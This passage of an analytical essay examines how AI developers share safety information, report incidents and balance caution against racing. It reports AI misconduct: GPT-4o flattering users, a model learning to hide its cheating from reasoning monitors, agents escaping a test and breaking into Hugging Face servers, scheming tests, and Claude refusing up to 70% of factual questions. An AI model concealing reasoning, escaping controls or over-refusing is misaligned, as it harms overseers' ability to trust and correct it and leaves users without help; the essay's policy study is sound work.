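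Two days of full use revealed what the tests had missed. OpenAI also realised how many people now asked ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier. Tests on the model alone could hardly have shown this change in how people used it. Gans had this kind of knowledge in mind when he argued that some harms show up only in use.

### What rivals can see for themselves

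When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update, other developers could see that something had gone wrong, but not why. According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including one that rewarded the model during training for the kind of answers users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. A rival that knows this can review how it uses thumbs-ups in its own training.

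Rivals learn even less from a restricted launch. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing, because the model was so good at hacking. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Google took a similar approach that autumn, releasing its model first to a select group of people who defend computer systems. Rivals can infer that both companies saw a danger in wider release, but not how strong the evidence was, or whether Google was partly following Anthropic's example. Faults are also less likely to become public when a model has so few users. Google did announce that its model had found a critical flaw in software used by hospitals worldwide, but that was a success and good publicity.

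Rivals cannot observe some of a developer's decisions, such as a pause in internal work, unless the developer announces them. In August 2026 OpenAI said that its upcoming model Astra might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls.

### What developers publish by choice

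When developers release a major new model, they usually publish a system card describing how they tested its safety. These cards mostly cover what happened before release. Accounts of things going wrong are rarer and often more useful.

In October 2026, Google published an account of a mistake in training one of its models. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch misbehaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalised the model when its written reasoning showed it taking shortcuts. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the figures from the model's safety card. During training, the model's use of words associated with cheating fell by 61%, but signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of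 cheating that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant. The penalty apparently taught the model to keep quiet about its shortcuts rather than avoid them.

The finding is useful to any developer tempted to penalise bad reasoning. Admitting it did Google little harm, since the run was small and did not contribute to any released model. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o was more embarrassing, but users had already seen the model's flattery. If developers mostly publish failures that are harmless or already known, rivals will learn least about those that would be damaging to admit.

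### What rivals tell each other

The main private channel is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the participants as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They exchange information about weaknesses in their models, threats such as attempts to steal or tamper with the models, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. Members may use what they receive only for safety and security.

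In an earlier progress update, the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Outsiders can't see these exchanges, so they can't verify the Forum's claim that the exchanges have made members' systems safer. Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese developers are not members, although the Forum wants to add more companies. It is also unclear whether the agreement covers faults like GPT-4o's flattery, which needed no attacker and threatened no large-scale disaster.

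In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. This gave each company direct evidence about its rival's systems without waiting for the rival to report a failure. But the tested models were already on the market, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the results came out.

### What the law makes them report

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves, on a cybersecurity problem. The agents escaped from the test environment and, to get the answers, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. About 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its part days later, KQED reported.

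California already had a reporting law, SB 53, which gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. But an official from that office told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Two of the law's four categories of incident, including loss of control of a model, apply only if someone has been killed or injured. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), legislators had narrowed some of the categories to incidents that result in actual harm. LawAI, a legal research institute, says it is far from clear whether the attack was reportable under California's law or the similar ones in New York and Illinois. The public learned of the attack because the victim noticed it and OpenAI came forward.

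| | Who must report | What | How fast | What rivals can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Anonymised, aggregated information, once a year from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers with revenue above \$500 million | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | Whatever the state includes in its annual reports |
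| The EU's AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the EU's voluntary code of practice, depending on the harm | Nothing as a matter of course |

Other developers do not receive the details of an incident under any of these laws. The laws are meant to inform governments, which LawAI says know much less about the technology than the companies do. Rivals would benefit only if officials passed on a warning.

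Large developers must also send California regular assessments of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. The Hugging Face attack began in internal testing, so these assessments cover the kind of risk that rivals would most like to know about, but the state keeps them confidential. Developers must publish safety frameworks and reports on new models, but the law sets no particular standard for these, according to the committee's analysis. Developers need only explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill more than 50 people or do \$1 billion in damage.

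After the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law it had once opposed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A company that must disclose its failures loses less if its competitors must too. In September, state lawmakers from California, New York and Illinois called on the leading companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact, KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reported.

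### Reasons to hold back

The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if they fear penalties from regulators, lawsuits or the loss of a competitive advantage. To explain GPT-4o's flattery, for example, OpenAI had to describe part of how it trains its models. Embarrassment can also discourage companies from disclosing failures. A detailed report of a jailbreak can help attackers until every developer has fixed the weakness. Competitors who exchange information must also comply with antitrust law, and the Forum designed its agreement to do so.

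The Forum also argues against broad reporting duties. If telling a rival about a near miss could oblige a company to report it to the government, the company might tell nobody. The Forum has an interest in this argument, because the developers that support it would have to file the reports. But such duties would still give companies a reason to stay silent, and that reason would be weaker if the law protected what they told one another.

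An outside investigator can get round some of these obstacles by reading confidential material and publishing only the conclusions. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let three people working for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spend a total of six days at its offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Rivals could therefore learn far more about this failure than about most. But the visit was short, and no law required OpenAI to allow it.

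In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, one of whom had worked with METR. The company said they had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

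The researchers dispute this. Korbak, who was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, says the company told him he was dismissed for the way he had communicated with METR, and he says that talking to METR was his job. Wang says OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email, but that the company had given her this access for recruiting and she had asked the IT department to remove it. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers' joint letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

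Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, and that the company did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI has not disclosed the specific violations, so outsiders can't tell who is right. The researchers fear that the company will use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access. Even if OpenAI had good grounds, employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong may become more cautious about talking to outsiders.

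### Does one developer's failure predict another's?

In the models of earlier sections, the risky options were usually all good or all bad. AI systems resemble one another less closely than that. Suppose a developer thinks there is a chance $q$ that its system has a particular hidden flaw, and the same chance that its rival's system has it. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if either both have the flaw or neither does. If the rival's system turns out to have the flaw, the developer should raise its own estimate to

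$$q + \rho(1-q),$$

and if the rival's system turns out not to have it, the developer should lower its estimate to $q(1-\rho)$.

There seems to be no good estimate of $\rho$ for AI systems. Suppose it were 0.47, the figure Hodgson found for neighbouring oil blocks. A developer that saw a 20% chance of a flaw in its own system would then raise that estimate to 58% if it learned that a rival's system had the flaw, or lower it to 11% if it learned that the rival's system was sound. Silence from the rival is less reassuring than proof that its system is sound. If developers find every flaw but disclose only half of them, silence lowers the estimate only to 16%.

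Incidents in which AI systems escaped their developers' controls are evidence that the correlation is high. The Next Web reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed breakouts like OpenAI's within days of its announcement. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents, across all the major AI companies, of agents acting against their developers' or users' intentions. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones. The timing suggests that OpenAI's announcement either prompted its rivals to look for similar failures or made it easier to admit them. Either way, the rivals' earlier silence was not good evidence that their systems were safe.

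Google's accident with the training penalty also supports this. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* had reported in March 2025 that penalising a model's written reasoning could teach it to hide its cheating. The same thing then happened to Google's model. This resembles Krieger's finding that a drug's failure was most informative for companies whose own drugs worked in the same way.

Other faults differ from company to company. In its half of the 2025 exercise, OpenAI (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in tests of factual accuracy. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often and made more things up. Claude was also easier to jailbreak than these two models, but it kept its developer's instructions secret as well as they did or slightly better.

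Models from the same company differed too. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 did best in tests for scheming, in which a model deceives the people overseeing it, while Claude Opus 4 and o4-mini did worse. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that in Anthropic's tests, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped with misuse more readily than o3, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. A developer may therefore be unable to assume that even its own next model will behave like its last.

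These comparisons are rough. OpenAI found some of its test prompts by probing its own models and then reused them on Claude, so it could have missed weaknesses specific to Claude. All the models are also now several generations old.

A developer may have no way to test whether its model differs from a rival's in a way that matters. Cheng notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is better than any other current model at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test did not yet exist. If a rival had caught misbehaviour by reading its own model's reasoning, Google might therefore have been falsely confident that the same method would work on Gemini.

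How far one developer's failure applies to others probably depends on its cause. Any developer that rewards its models for thumbs-ups should worry about flattery, but GPT-4o's particular combination of changes may have no close equivalent elsewhere. To tell whether a failure came from a common practice or from changes specific to one model, a rival needs an explanation as detailed as the one OpenAI gave. Anonymised, aggregated information from a state office is unlikely to provide that detail.

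## Judging whether AI developers deploy too cautiously or too recklessly

A developer can experiment with an AI system by releasing it and seeing what happens, or by paying for careful tests first. Other developers can learn from both, and a group of developers can easily do too much of one and too little of the other.

Suppose four developers have similar systems, and there is a 20% chance that all four share a hidden fault. Releasing a system earns its developer \$100 million. If the fault exists, each release does \$1 billion of damage, of which the developer pays \$200 million and outsiders bear the rest. A \$50 million test would show for certain whether the fault exists, and everyone would see the result.

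A developer that releases without testing expects to make \$60 million. The test would spare it a \$100 million loss in one case out of five, which is worth \$20 million, less than the test costs, so it doesn't test. The test would save the four developers \$80 million in total, so they would pay for it if they acted together. Acting separately, they all release without testing. On average, each release then does \$200 million of damage for \$100 million of profit.

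Whether developers release too much depends on what users gain. If each system is worth \$300 million to its users beyond what they pay, even an untested release does more good than harm on average. The test would still be worth \$480 million because, if the fault is there, it would stop four releases that each do \$600 million more harm than good. It is therefore easier to show that developers test too little than that they release too much.

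### Reasons to hold back

Most of what developers learn from a release comes from breakdowns, as in Example B, where agents start too late because each would rather the others took the risk. In the example above, a developer that let a rival release first would learn what the test would have shown, so waiting would be worth \$20 million. The wait can also be short. The flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update, for example, was obvious within two days.

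Yet there seems to be no documented case of a developer holding back a finished system to see how a rival's fared. The closest is Google's restricted launch of Gemini 4 Argon, some months after Anthropic's restricted launch of Claude Mythos Preview, but Google may have had the same worries as Anthropic. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the opposite in general terms, without counting cases, saying that a rival's announcement leads developers to release sooner and cut safety evaluations short. Still, free-riding on releases is probably weak, because a rival's uneventful launch reveals only part of what a developer needs to know about its own system, and a developer that releases late can lose customers.

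Free-riding on tests is more plausible, especially on research into how to test, which any developer can copy. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that competition should make AI companies spend a good deal on preventing many kinds of accident, because safety is hard to separate from product quality. It also argues that they neglect research into rare catastrophes. Free-riding would produce this neglect, since such research helps every developer and doesn't increase sales. But companies would also neglect the research if they thought catastrophe very unlikely.

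A badly placed safety rule can encourage free-riding. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that makes a general-purpose AI system and a specialist company that adapts it for a use such as medical screening. Either can make the product safer, and in the simplest version a safer product earns more. Suppose each unit of safety earns 4, which the two companies share equally, and adding $x$ units costs a company $x^2$. Without regulation, each adds one unit, so the product's safety is 2 and each company makes a profit of 3.

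Suppose a regulator requires the specialist's product to have a safety level of at least 1.8. The developer can then skip safety work, because the specialist has to reach 1.8 alone. Safety falls from 2 to 1.8, the developer's profit rises to 3.6 and the specialist's falls to about 0.4. A rule that covers only the companies adapting a model can therefore reduce the safety work done by the company that built it. If the regulator instead requires 1.2 from the developer and 2.5 from the finished product, the product is safer and both companies earn more than they did without any rule. In the full model, the two companies also bargain over how to share the revenue.

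The other argument that developers are too cautious is that delay deprives people of something useful. OpenAI's chief executive said in an interview that he would not accept severe limits on access in exchange for preventing every hack and scam, because he expects people to do far more good than harm with AI (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*). He and his colleagues add in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this view, but the argument is sound in principle because developers do not collect everything their users gain. For ordinary faults, this may be the strongest reason to worry about excessive caution, though the size of the loss from delay remains a guess.

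### Reasons to hurry

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates a well-known model of an AI race that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in 2016. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding a disaster that would leave every team with nothing.

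Suppose there are two teams, each equally likely to have any capability from 0 to 1. Let $e$ be the share of the prize's value that a team loses if its rival wins safely. If the teams know each other's capabilities and the stronger one leads by $\Delta$, it can choose a safety of at most

$$s = \min\left(1, \frac{\Delta}{e}\right).$$

When each team cares only about winning ($e = 1$), the stronger team sets its safety level equal to its lead, because if it chose more, the weaker team would do better to cut its own safety and win. The lead is $1/3$ on average, so the chance of disaster is 67%. If each team values a rival's safe win half as much as its own, the chance falls to 42%. This is an argument for a windfall clause, in which developers promise to share very large profits.

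Knowing more makes these teams less safe. If neither team knew even its own capability, each would choose a safety level of $1/2$. At that level, a little more safety would raise a team's chance of avoiding disaster if it won by as much as it lowered its chance of winning. The chance of disaster would be 50% instead of 67%.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, apply a model of this kind to states developing a dangerous military technology. They find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes a large difference to who wins. Once states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart and harder if they are close. In the two-team example, the chance of disaster is 20% with a known lead of 0.8 and 95% with a known lead of 0.05.

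Secrecy looks worse when developers can respond to one another over time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find that mutual restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their latest capabilities for a while, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a longer lead before its rival reacts. This setting seems closer to that of AI developers, who choose their pace repeatedly and often have stronger models than they have released. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing may also increase secrecy and leave less time for safety research.

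Even so, a little more openness may not help. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that each firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped, and may doubt that the rival would ever stop. Each firm then prefers to stop second, once it is sure the other has stopped. This is free-riding again, but here it makes agents too slow to give up a risky option rather than too slow to try one. Faster detection reduces the loss from waiting for confirmation, so at moderate levels of trust it can at first prevent an early stop, and make one possible again only when detection is very fast.

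How much faster do developers go because they are racing? Gan estimates this for the period between AI that can automate the engineering of machine-learning systems and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Going slower gives safety research time to catch up. A lab should accept another month's delay if this removes enough danger, and Gan works out how much is enough. Under a common rule the threshold is $r$, the monthly discount rate. For each of $N$ racing labs it is

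$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi,$$

where $\pi$ is the prize's share of what the labs have at stake and $\kappa$ measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds of winning. With three labs and Gan's numbers, a month's delay must lower the cumulative hazard by 8.3 percentage points before a racing lab accepts it, compared with 0.25 under a common rule. The prize accounts for 7.5 of the 8.3.

| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
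|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs, with a prize that doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures are a scenario, not a forecast. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability, then chooses $\kappa$ to fit. So the model can't show that labs are racing, but it does show that if they are moving this fast, impatience and disregard for rivals' losses explain little of their speed, and the prize must matter a great deal.

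Gan also finds that labs race faster when safety research improves, which offsets part of the benefit. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept their pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Because they would speed up, it would fall only to 66%.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence of racing from a laboratory game. People competed in pairs for at least five rounds, choosing between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Players chose unsafe development when they were falling behind. Companies may behave differently because they have boards, lawyers and reputations. States may also behave differently. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that when rivals are only moderately hostile, the one that is behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches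 up.

AI executives themselves describe their industry as a race. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. In September, Amodei called for slower development and the heads of other companies agreed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman said slower development would have drawbacks but be worth it. These statements fit a game in which each firm wants to stop only if the others do. The executives also risk little by making them, since nobody has to slow down until everyone agrees.

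On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip-maker Nvidia signed the agreement that followed, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. As Gan notes, it has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes its terms as pressing ahead and self-policing.

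The best evidence against an all-out race is that OpenAI slowed down alone. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* (2026) reported that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. Altman said OpenAI would act unilaterally until the field agreed on shared standards, according to ABC News. So developers will give up some speed when a danger is plain. But Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reported that the incident had caught OpenAI officials unaware, so the slowdown is weak evidence of how much risk the company had been willing to run beforehand.

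### How much of the damage do developers bear?

Nobody has measured this share, but developers' behaviour gives a rough lower limit. In the first changed version of Example B, agents who bore less than half the damage kept using a machine they knew to be bad. OpenAI withdrew its flattering model within days, so its own losses from that fault, mostly to its reputation, must have outweighed the trouble of returning to the earlier version. Developers probably bear enough of the damage from visible faults in their own products to correct them. They bear much less when victims can't tell which system harmed them, or when the damage is more than a company could pay.

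If a catastrophe would hurt all four developers and each counts only its own losses, each may accept four times the risk that they should accept as a group, as in the second changed version of Example B. The right limit is even lower if the rest of the world would lose far more than the developers and gain little from their going ahead.

### Learning by release, or only one try

OpenAI argues that it should release systems early and often because nobody can foresee every fault. 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese account of a New York Times story, reports that Altman described the recent break-ins by OpenAI's models as learning experiences. He said the only way anyone knows to make the technology safe is to bring it into contact with the real world. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment. In 2025 it said it had come to expect AI to become more capable in a series of steps, so it could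 learn from each system how to make the next one safe.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, dispute this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that engineers can practise on AI too weak to overpower humanity, but that their methods must then work the first time on AI strong enough to do so, because a failure would leave nobody to learn from it. They compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't bring back for repairs.

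Both sides agree that today's systems fail in small ways and that developers can learn from these failures. They disagree about whether small failures predict large ones, and so whether fixing the small ones also prevents the large ones.

A little arithmetic shows how much depends on this. Suppose development continues after each small failure, and there would be $w$ visible small failures, on average, for every disaster. Suppose also that a share $m$ of them lead to a repair that would prevent the disaster too. The chance that such a repair comes first is

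$$\frac{wm}{1+wm}.$$

With 20 small failures per disaster, this is 91% if half the repairs carry over, 50% if one in twenty does, and 17% if one in a hundred does. A long list of repaired faults therefore reassures only people who already believe that the repairs carry over.

Yudkowsky and Soares's strongest reply to OpenAI is that a more capable system might hide its faults until it no longer needed to, whereas a weak system that misbehaves gets caught. Repairs can also remove the warning without fixing the fault, as Google found when it accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning. Such a repair lowers $w$ and looks like progress, but it doesn't make disaster less likely.

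The best reply in OpenAI's defense is that holding systems back doesn't provide a second try either. If developers keep building but release nothing, they and everyone else will face the first dangerous system with less experience of how AI fails in use. This is a persuasive argument against building in secret, but less so against building more slowly, which Altman has supported.

Altman also told his interviewer that the world should accept "risks that we understand" but not catastrophic ones. Yudkowsky and Soares could agree with that and still object that developers can't tell in advance which kind of risk they are taking.

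The Hugging Face attack partly supports both sides. It was a small failure that gave OpenAI warning of larger ones, and OpenAI acted on it. But the warning came from an internal test, so developers can sometimes learn from real failures without releasing a model. The similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta had a different cause. ABC News reports that only OpenAI's models escaped from a closed test, while in the other cases the developer had given the model internet access, deliberately or by mistake. A stronger test environment would have prevented OpenAI's incident but not the others, which suggests that a fix for one incident carries over to others less well than their apparent similarity implies.

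### A fault that a developer can undo

The update that made GPT-4o flatter users was a survivable failure. OpenAI could quickly undo it, so Gans's model favours wide use in this case. Rivals lost little and learned something. But some users, who had no say in the decision, received bad advice at vulnerable moments.

On this evidence, releasing an updated chatbot was not reckless, but OpenAI tested too little. A more gradual release might not have helped, since the first users to try the update liked it. A test for flattery would have cost little compared with a failed launch, and other developers could have copied the test.

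Wide release would look reckless if some users had come to serious harm within those two days, or if the fault had been one that takes years to show, such as growing dependence on the chatbot, because restoring the old version would not have undone the damage. Developers would look too cautious if they regularly held back better models for months over faults that users would report within a day and developers could reverse.

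### A failure that nobody can undo

Now suppose a developer has a system that might escape human control and cause a catastrophe. Letting a rival go first doesn't protect the developer, because a rival's disaster would destroy both. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes this point about a winner-take-all race. The risk of a costly mistake is normally a reason to delay, but waiting is worth less in such a race, because a developer that waits may come second and would still suffer the catastrophe. This removes the usual source of excessive caution, but developers are still racing and their mistakes would still harm others. Without strong evidence that the system is safe, we should expect developers to be too reckless, perhaps by a wide margin.

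We should also expect developers to test too little, although tests are now the only safe way to learn. Tests can reveal much about what a model can do. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded before release that its model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, and that it needed stronger safeguards. It is harder to test whether a model would misuse its abilities, since a capable model might behave well only when watched. The need for such tests is also growing. Amodei expects that biological risks may soon follow the present risks to cybersecurity, and that serious risks from AI acting by itself may come soon after.

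The verdict would change if repairs turned out to carry over to stronger models. Before training each new model, a developer could list the faults that earlier repairs should prevent, then let outsiders look for them. If 60 such repairs all held in the stronger model, the true failure rate would probably be below 5%. If many of the faults came back, Yudkowsky and Soares's case would be stronger. Even 60 successes would not be conclusive, because none would come from a system able to defeat its overseers, but they would be much better evidence than a year without a disaster. If a dangerous system would cause a disaster once a decade on average, a year without one lowers a 5% chance that the system is dangerous only to about 4.5%.

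In a second useful test, one team plants dangerous tendencies in some models, and another team tries to find them without knowing which models have them. If the second team regularly misses them, a clean result on a real system is only weak evidence that the system is safe. If it finds nearly all of them, in models as capable as the one awaiting release, the estimated danger could fall below the level a group should accept. Further delay would then begin to look too cautious, and the benefits that Altman describes would count fully in favor of release.
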